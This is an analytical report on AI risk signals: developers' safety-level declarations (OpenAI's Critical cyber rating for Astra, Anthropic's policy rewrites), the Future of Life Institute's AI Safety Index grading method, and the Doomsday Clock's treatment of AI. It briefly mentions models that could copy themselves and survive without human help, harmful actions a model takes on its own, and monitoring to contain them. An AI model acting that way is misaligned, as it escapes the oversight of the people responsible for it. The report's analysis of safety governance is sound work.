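If the loss would be a hundred times the cost of the safeguards, the company should apply them whenever the probability of that loss is above 1%. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says what probability it means by "cannot rule out", so outsiders can't tell whether a declaration reflects a 5% or a 60% chance.

Anthropic first acted on this principle in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this capability, though it had not concluded that it did. The ASL-3 standard required safeguards that would withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that would stop criminals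 and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights.

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

The precautionary standard gives earlier warning, but it makes the signal depend on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. When a model gets the top score on every available test, its developer may be unable to rule out that it has reached a threshold, even if it is still well short of it. A harder test could then lead the developer to reverse the declaration without any change in the model.

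### Four weeks with Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

The company held back some of its work during these weeks but never stopped developing Astra altogether. Much of the work it held back was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for how well it does.

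| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | Held back | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Astra work that met them |
| 18 August | May be Critical | The largest planned training run and many Astra workloads | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 1 September | Critical | Some small experimental runs | The large run, restarted on 28 August |
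| 3 September | Critical, and released | The most advanced hacking functions, for most users | General use, with extra monitoring |

OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's. OpenAI later explained that the pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had played no part, so it would be wrong to cite the pause as a consequence of the Critical rating.

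OpenAI's framework had a stricter rule, which required the company to halt further development if a model reached Critical until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, when Astra may have reached Critical, OpenAI was still promising a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

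The 1 September statement set two requirements for models with Astra's hacking ability. Safeguards must prevent malicious users from attacking hardened systems with the model, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. If these requirements count as the missing standard, OpenAI arguably kept to its rule, because it had not confirmed the rating before that date. But it would have written the standard while a particular model was waiting for release, and OpenAI itself judged that the model met it.

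The evidence for the rating is strong, though it does not exactmatch the wording of the threshold exactly. Besides running benchmarks, OpenAI had experts try Astra against a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model combined unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a single file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control. These are serious attacks, but they involve two kinds of target, and the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. In Irregular's outside tests, Astra failed against the fully hardened targets. Given the same evidence, a different committee could have stayed at "cannot rule out".

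### Anthropic stops defining future levels

"AI Safety Level" originally described both models and the safeguards around them. Since October 2024 it has described only the safeguards, so ASL-3 is a level of safeguards, unlike OpenAI's "Critical", which is a level of model capability.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and stopped defining future levels in advance. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the term "ASL" for protections already in place (Appendix B). Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls for models that do not yet exist "overly rigid". It prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make, such as a strong case that a model will not make it significantly easier for small groups to cause a catastrophe. The company still promises at least ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it may never announce "ASL-4".

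The rewrite also removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic had described its earlier policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It now argues that one company cannot keep the overall risk low alone. It says that if a careful developer stopped while its rivals continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

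Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, accept that the collective-action problem is real. They worry most that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would also have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. They doubt that a document admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would get the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

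However, they became more positive as they studied the policy. They had never thought a pause likely, and the old commitment had an escape clause in case competitors did not adopt similar protections. They conclude that it is better to be honest about such limits than to leave a promise in the policy that Anthropic would not follow. The new policy also keeps existing safeguards and adds Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. The policy guarantees outside review only in narrow circumstances.

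The Risk Reports probably give specialists more information than a level number did. But they work less well as a public warning, because a long document published twice a year gets less news coverage than a company halting work on its best model.

### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the point at which AI can automate AI research. Its 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 protections, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development. In March 2025 it split that new threshold into a lower one, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and a higher one,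 a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

At that time, Anthropic could rule out both by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR's time horizons have since reached 27 hours, so Anthropic probably can no longer rule them out this way.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy dropped the lower threshold and kept only a version of the higher one. Anthropic revised that in April and again in July.

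Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or the company expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, they make a ninefold gain, so doubling the pace would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year, rather than 18-fold.

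In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI systems would not meet the threshold if their research only kept progress at its usual pace, even if progress would have slowed to half that pace without them. The systems would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration.

Each change has a reasonable explanation, and Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold is hard to pin down. But a "not reached" from 2025 and a "not reached" from late 2026 would refer to different thresholds, so comparing them would not show a trend. The company also dropped the lower threshold just as it was finding it difficult to say that its models were below that level.

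Developers can also change the protections a level requires. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal its weights. That may be true, but the change weakened the standard eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4, the first model that had to meet it.

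### Three companies, three scales

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" as levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody acts to reduce that risk. In April 2026 the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas to catch less extreme risks sooner. Google DeepMind uses "Critical" in the name of a whole class of thresholds, while OpenAI uses it for the higher of its two thresholds.

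The companies also disagree about which dangers deserve a level. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that much of the solution lay with society as a whole. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a level for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

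A chart combining developers' declared levels would be misleading about hacking. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, and the February rewrite stopped listing cyberattacks as a subject for continued assessment. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, it therefore had no level to declare. OpenAI was meanwhile rating its own models High. A chart for that spring would have shown a danger at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, although Mythos Preview did at least as well as OpenAI's best model in AISI's tests.

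The order of the levels is meaningful within one company's scale, at least until the company rewrites the definitions. There is no established way to convert one company's levels into another's. Creating one would require testing the same models against each company's thresholds, and the results would still be a matter of opinion because the thresholds are worded so broadly.

### Reasons to declare and reasons to keep quiet

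A company has a reason not to declare that a model has reached a higher safety level if doing so triggers expensive duties. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic made this point about its own earlier policy, under which reaching a higher threshold could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. A company can avoid the declaration without lying by commissioning another test, giving more weight to the reassuring results, or deciding that the threshold needs a clearer definition.

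OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. The company also delayed training runs and warned customers that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

A declaration can also advertise a model. OpenAI introduced Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and in the next sentence as its first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Some customers and investors will read both as praise. The best commercial time to declare is when the safeguards are ready and the product is about to go on sale, because the label then has little downside and attracts attention. The confirmed rating of 1 September fits this pattern.

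The August statement looks less like marketing. OpenAI made it within a day of reaching its conclusion, had no finished product to sell, and suspended some of its own work. The statement may still have impressed investors, but it is the more believable of the two announcements because OpenAI gave up more.

The absence of a declaration is much harder to interpret. It may mean that the model is safe, that its developer has no threshold for the danger in question, that the tests were poor, or that the company preferred not to know. Developers of open-weight models may have no policy at all. AISI found that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, a model with Astra's hacking abilities could be free to download between January and April 2027, and its developer might not declare anything.

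Even an honest declaration of the same level may come with weaker safeguards in future. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

### The comparison with hurricane categories

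Hurricane categories are an example of a graded public warning run by an independent body. The Saffir–Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into five categories by sustained wind speed, and the highest begins at 157 miles per hour. The US National Hurricane Center assigns the category from aircraft, satellite and other measurements. It has no commercial interest in the rating, and the ratings do not depend on voluntary participation.

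Fixed thresholds also allow later corrections. Ten years after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, scientists re-examined the measurements and raised its rating from Category 4 to Category 5. An AI company could do something similar by keeping its old models and retesting them whenever it changed a threshold or a test.

The hurricane scale and AI safety levels share a weakness, because both measure the hazard and not the damage. Katrina was a Category 3 storm when it reached Louisiana in 2005, but most of the destruction in New Orleans came from flooding, which wind speed does not measure. Similarly, a Critical rating does not measure how well hospitals and power companies have protected their networks.

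Even with an independent assessor, safety levels would differ from hurricane categories in two ways. No single physical quantity measures dangerous ability as wind speed measures hurricanes, and the best models keep improving, whereas hurricanes weaken. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so once a model reaches it, later models will get the same label however much better at hacking they become. A scale with no upper limit, like the one for earthquakes, would solve this, but it would amount to another capability curve.

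The companies have begun to discuss common standards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared measurements and incident reporting. The same month, 李's *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cited a report by The Information that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted the industry to explore independent audits without waiting for legislation. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.

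A body that the three companies create and pay for would be better than each company rating its own models. It would still be less independent than the Hurricane Center, especially if developers could leave when they disliked a rating. A government institute such as AISI is more like the Hurricane Center, but it depends on developers for early access and publishes test results rather than levels.

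### How far the word "Critical" travelled

News of Astra's rating spread well beyond AI specialists. In India, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* carried a news agency's account of the August statement. After the rating was official, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) covered it for security professionals, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) covered it for people who run technology in education. However, many of the outlets serve readers who work in technology or follow it, and coverage does not show that anyone else noticed or remembered the news.

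News coverage did not always keep the precautionary wording. On 8 August the Apple news site iClarified ran *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026). Its summary correctly stated that OpenAI could not rule out the level, but the headline presented that possibility as fact. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) was more careful. Anyone who had seen the iClarified headline would have learned little from the September headlines, although OpenAI had gathered a good deal of evidence in between.

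A declaration is a weak measurement. Anyone can record its date and wording, but two teams with the same test results could easily disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold, because words such as "many" and "hardened" have no fixed meaning. The required safeguards are also unclear. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the standard for High models "super vague" and says readers cannot tell how much assurance would be enough. Counting declarations would not help, because the total would depend on how many companies have policies and how many thresholds each one sets.

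Declarations do better on credibility, at least when they harm the company's interests. Outside tests can also support them. AISI found that Astra took over the institute's best-protected simulated network on every attempt. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI invented the danger to sell a product, though it does not prove that the Critical rating was right.

A declaration's salience depends heavily on its label. "ASL-3" means nothing to an outsider, and even an informed reader may be unsure whether a higher number is good news, because it indicates both a more dangerous model and stronger protection against it. "Critical" needs no explanation, and someone who saw the headline once could probably remember a week later that OpenAI had built an AI that was dangerously good at hacking. But OpenAI released Astra two days after calling its hacking ability Critical, and people who don't know about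 the safeguards may conclude that the word is less serious than it sounds.

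## The AI Safety Index: grading the companies

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, outsiders grade AI companies from A+ to F, whereas safety-level declarations come from the companies themselves. In the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C. Three companies failed: xAI (which makes Grok), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France).

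### From documents to letters

The institute's staff choose the companies, mainly by how capable their models are. For the July 2026 edition, they consulted Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, and considered whether each company was still investing in frontier models. They also made sure to include at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

They then gathered evidence until 3 June. Most of it was public, such as system cards, company policies, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent the companies a survey about matters that companies seldom disclose, including how employees can report safety concerns. Five of the nine replied.

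The staff sort this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. The table shows the July 2026 grades.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Dangerous-capability tests, outside testing | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ to F |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | 9 | B- | C | C | C- to F |
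| Safety frameworks | Policies that set capability thresholds | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- to F |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling very capable AI | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | all F |
| Governance and accountability | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ to F |
| Information sharing | Openness about models, incident reporting, lobbying | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ to D- |

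Seven volunteer reviewers grade the evidence. The institute selects them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. The best known is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sharon Li also do academic research on AI. Robert Trager studies AI governance at Oxford, and Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

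Each reviewer grades the companies in the domains closest to his or her own field. The grading sheets set absolute standards for each letter, but reviewers decide for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves. The institute converts the letters to numbers (A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, and so on down to 0.7 for D- and 0 for F) and averages them:

domain score = sum of the reviewers' grades ÷ number of reviewers

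overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

Every domain has equal weight, so the four indicators for existential safety together count as much as the ten for information sharing. Good marks in one domain can also make up for bad marks in another. For example, Anthropic's B+ for information sharing offsets its D+ for existential safety, although openness would help little if the company lost control of a model.

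### A few hundredths of a point

Converting Anthropic's six letters back into numbers gives

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

Averaging the letter grades gives a score 0.11 below the published overall score of 2.66, so the Future of Life Institute must average the exact domain scores, which it evidently rounds down to get the letters. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), for example, Google DeepMind scored 2.68 for risk assessment and got a C+, because a B- starts at 2.70.

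The institute's headline findings depend on rounding down. If it rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI would have a C+, and only Mistral would fail. The institute could no longer report that no company scored above a C+, or that one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed. Rounding down is a reasonable convention, but a reader who sees only the letter grades cannot tell how much it affects the results.

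OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025, just above the 2.30 needed for a C+. In July 2026 it scored 2.28 and dropped to a C. If one of n reviewers in a domain raises a grade by d points, the overall score rises by d ÷ (6 × n). In a domain with three reviewers, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if one of them had graded it about 0.36 points higher, roughly the step from a C+ to a B-. The institute seems to have been unsure about the letter, since its full report calls the 2.28 a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

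### Four editions

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2024) in December 2024 and the second, *AI Safety Index* (2025), in July 2025. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes IEEE Spectrum's summary of the 2024 results, in which Anthropic received a C and the other five companies received a D+ or lower, including a failing grade for Meta. A dash in the table means the edition did not include the company.

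| | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
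| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The order of the top three has not changed since July 2025. Scores lower down vary much more, and some of that variation probably comes from changes in the method. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between July and December 2025, then fell by more than half. It had no published safety framework in any of these editions, yet its score for frameworks rose from 0 to 0.55 in December. The institute had admitted in July that its method was "rather Western-centric". For the December edition, it gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, and Li and Zeng joined the panel.

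The institute also moves indicators between domains. In July 2025, lobbying counted towards governance, and reviewers marked OpenAI down for opposing AI safety laws. By December the institute had moved lobbying to information sharing, and OpenAI's governance grade had risen from C- to C+. The two governance grades therefore measure different things, although the move was not the only change between July and December.

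Some grades are hard to reconcile with the evidence. In July 2025 the reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company to have run an uplift trial for its flagship model, and Anthropic scored 2.5 for risk assessment. In December the institute listed the lack of a new trial as a deterioration, but Anthropic's risk assessment score rose to 3.18.

Over the same months, OpenAI's score for current harms fell from 3.0 to 1.77. Cumming (2025) attributes the general fall in that domain largely to incidents involving ChatGPT in the institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. None of the domain's seven indicators covered incidents at the time. The reviewers were right to consider them, and the institute has since added an indicator for them, but the episode shows how much a grade can depend on factors outside the published list of indicators.

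### How closely the reviewers agree

The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no measure of agreement between reviewers. It acknowledges that letting reviewers choose their own weights makes their grades less consistent. The July 2026 edition notes one disagreement, about governance at the lowest-scoring companies. Some reviewers found almost nothing to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

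The Future of Life Institute published every domain score in the July 2025 edition, which gives indirect evidence of how many reviewers graded each domain, because only certain averages are possible for a given number of reviewers. In risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and governance, all 28 scores are consistent with two reviewers. Four or six reviewers could also have produced these scores, but then at least one score would probably have had a finer fraction. The existential-safety scores are consistent with three reviewers. In information sharing, every score equals a single letter grade, which would happen if there was only one reviewer or if all the reviewers agreed.

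If two people graded risk assessment, they differed by at least a full letter on both Google DeepMind and OpenAI after reading the same evidence. Google DeepMind's 1.8 can only be the average of a C+ and a D+, and OpenAI's 2.2 can only be the average of a B- and a C-, or of an A- and a D-.

In December 2025 the institute clearly improved the index by requiring at least three reviewers for each domain score. But if individual grades typically vary by about 0.7 points, an average of 18 grades (three reviewers in each of six domains) has a standard error of about 0.7 ÷ √18, or 0.16, so OpenAI's fall of 0.03 is meaningless. This calculation treats the grades as independent, but a strict reviewer is probably strict everywhere. Strictness largely cancels out when the same panel compares companies, so the gap between the top three and the rest is much more trustworthy than any letter grade.

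### Conduct rather than danger

The index grades how responsibly a company behaves, so a careful company can outrank a careless one even if the careful company's models are more dangerous. Anthropic ranked first in July 2026, a few months after judging Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Mistral ranked last, though few people would expect its models to be as dangerous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises business readers that the scores are more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products, and that they do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

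The index partly rewards companies for publishing information. In each of the last two editions, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Meta did not answer in 2025 but did in 2026, and rose from sixth to fourth. xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. The survey may not explain the changes in their grades, because companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer it. Anthropic also came first in July 2025 without answering.

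However, replying to the survey is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Another is whether the company has endorsed the institute's own statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree that it is safe. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, going from an F to an A on one of them would add about 0.07 (4 ÷ 60) to the overall score, more than three times the margin by which OpenAI missed a C+.

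The institute accepts much of this criticism. It says its benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm AI does, and that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that is merely secretive. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Rewarding disclosure is still defensible, since outsiders can check a policy only if it is published.

Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that businesses can add their own safeguards to such models and that open models prevent a few companies from deciding what is safe for everyone. The July 2025 reviewers criticised open releases because users can remove the protections, but acknowledged that running a model on your own computers gives the best privacy. Openness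 does not explain all of Mistral's low score, because a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework and answer a survey.

### Weaker pledges, higher grades

The July 2026 reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. In some cases a pause now depends on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the months before, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had said they could support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers would apply only if several companies, including some in China, stopped together, on terms others could verify.

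The grades hardly reflect this finding. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-. OpenAI kept its C+, and only Google DeepMind's grade fell, from C+ to C. The reviewers credited Anthropic with detailed thresholds and provision for outside review, and Meta with better analysis of how its models could cause harm. Anthropic's improvement may have been tiny, since it had missed a B- by 0.05 in December. Someone who followed only the grades would have missed the retreat and might have thought that policies were improving.

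### A campaigner as examiner

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to regulate AI much more strictly, and poor grades help its case. Time noted that the institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training large models drew 30,000 signatures. In February 2026, the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation. According to Axios, several of the index's reviewers share the institute's concern about advanced AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody", but the institute states in its latest summary that the index should create "reputational pressure".

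The institute defends the index by saying that independent experts, mostly academics, do the grading and that it publishes the evidence they used. This is a useful safeguard, but it covers only the grading. Institute staff choose the companies, the indicators, the evidence and the experts.

Worried experts would probably mark every company down, which affects the level of the grades more than the ranking. Readers could also doubt the ranking because Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic, which has come first in every edition. The reviewers, not the founders, set the grades, but a rival with a C could fairly bring up his investment.

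### Other ratings of the same companies

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety policies, also scored them in July 2025. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also put Anthropic (2.15) ahead of OpenAI (2.0) for safety frameworks, with the other three tied at 1.5. The institute had used SaferAI's analysis as the evidence for that domain, so the two results are not independent.

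Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is more independent. It scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about building and releasing their models. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 and xAI tied for last with 14. That same month, the AI Safety Index ranked xAI fourth of eight, ahead of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, all of which scored higher than xAI on the Stanford index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved in the AI Safety Index between July and December.

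The two indexes measure different things, so they need not agree. IBM's openness about its training data is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, and the AI Safety Index does not cover IBM. But the disagreement over xAI suggests that a company's mid-table rank in either index depends heavily on who wrote the questions.

### What the press and the companies made of it

The index gets a lot of press attention. The Future of Life Institute lists coverage of the December 2025 edition in The New York Times, the Financial Times, Reuters and Nature, among others. Headlines about the July 2026 edition included "Nobody Gets an A". Reporters also like the quotable remarks released with each edition. Davies (2025) took the headline *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* from Tegmark's complaint that a sandwich shop, unlike an AI company, needs a health inspection before it opens. The Philadelphia Inquirer's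 *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) led with the comparison to emerging global standards. The institute itself sometimes treats the index as a race, as in the press release *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025).

It is harder to establish whether the index changes what companies do. Three of seven companies answered the survey in July 2025, five of eight in December and five of nine in July 2026. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. In *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), he cites Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement. He is not a neutral source, but it is easy to check which companies have published their whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 only OpenAI had, and the institute urged the others to follow. A year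 later Anthropic had done so. The index may have helped, but California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, gave the company another reason.

### The report card against the three tests

The index does poorly on measurability. New York also gives letter grades to restaurants, such as Tegmark's sandwich shop. A health inspector visits the kitchen and adds up points for each violation, and a total of 13 or fewer earns an A. Two inspectors who find the same violations should give the same grade. The index's reviewers have no such table of points, and they mostly read what the companies have published about themselves. The institute could reduce the problem by releasing each reviewer's grades without names and by having each new panel regrade some of the previous edition's evidence. This would show how much of a change in grades came from the companies and how much from the panel.

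The index's letter grades are less credible than the facts they are based on. The companies have no control over who grades them, but a campaigning organisation chooses the panel, and the panel grades in private, so a sceptic has good reason to discount the grades. The sceptic can still check the facts, such as whether a company has published a safety framework or changed its promise to pause.

The index's greatest strength is its salience, because readers know from school that an F is bad. The top grade, a C+, is a weaker warning. Many people would regard it as a pass, but the institute means that even the best company is far from adequate. The top grade has stayed the same for three editions, which gives newspapers less to report. Some readers will also assume that the company with the best grade makes the least dangerous AI.

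The existential-safety grades would make a clearer warning than the overall grades. No company has scored above a D+ in the last three editions, and in July 2026 six of the nine got an F. A newspaper could report that no leading AI company got better than a D+ for its plans to keep control of the AI it is building. Raising the best grade by a full letter would still leave it at a C+, so a few hundredths of a point would not change the message. However, the grades depend on what the panel thinks an adequate plan would look like, and the reviewers' own fears about AI probably matter more in this domain than in any other.

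## The Doomsday Clock and its references to AI

The Doomsday Clock is a picture of a clock on which midnight stands for a global catastrophe caused by people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit magazine and website, announces each January how close the hands are to midnight. On 27 January 2026 it moved them from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest they have ever been, and cited AI among the dangers.

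Like the AI Safety Index, the Clock turns a panel's opinions into something anyone can read at a glance. But the index covers only AI companies, while the Clock combines nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and new technologies in a single time. Newspapers often present that time as partly a warning about AI, so we need to know how much AI affects where the panel sets the Clock.

### How the board sets the time

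The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the clock's time. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, its 18 members have backgrounds ranging from diplomacy to nuclear science and meet twice a year to discuss events and trends. They consult colleagues in other fields and the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, which included eight Nobel laureates in 2026. The Bulletin publishes the time in late January with a statement of the reasons.

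The board does not use a formula to turn evidence into a clock time. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, said in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the board does not feed data into computers to get a number. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, the Bulletin's representative said that the experts have to set aside all nuance and decide whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. The published statements do not explain why "worse" meant four seconds rather than two or ten, and they do not include votes or individual estimates.

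The Clock's first setting was not based on evidence. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the Clock for a magazine cover in June 1947 and put the hand at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. It became an indicator in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hand to three minutes to midnight. He decided every later move until his death in 1973, when the board of directors took over. In 2007 the directors extended the Clock from nuclear war to climate change, the life sciences and other emerging technologies, which allowed it to cover AI.

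The Doomsday Clock began as a picture that experts later gave a meaning, whereas the ozone maps began as instrument readings. The picture still explains much of the Clock's success, because almost everyone can read a clock, and a countdown suggests that disaster will come unless somebody stops it.

### AI in the yearly statements

AI had entered the Clock's statements by January 2016, when the Clock stood at three minutes to midnight. TechRadar's *Scientists behind Doomsday Clock warn of impending Skynet future* reported that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed AI with biotechnology and cyber threats as an emerging danger and was particularly concerned about robotic weapons. The Bulletin's *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017) gave autonomous machines one paragraph, in which the board worried most about weapons that decide to kill without human input. The board also discussed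 fake news and election hacking, but blamed people for them, not AI. In 2019, the Bulletin's *A new abnormal* still used the standard description of the Clock's subject as nuclear weapons, climate change and "new technologies emerging in other domains".

ChatGPT changed how the Doomsday Clock statements treated AI. In the Bulletin's *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the board called the advance of generative AI the previous year's most significant development in disruptive technology. The board worried mainly that AI would spread false information, that armies were adopting it quickly, and that authoritarian governments were using it to watch and censor their citizens. It called the idea that AI might threaten human existence "highly contested".

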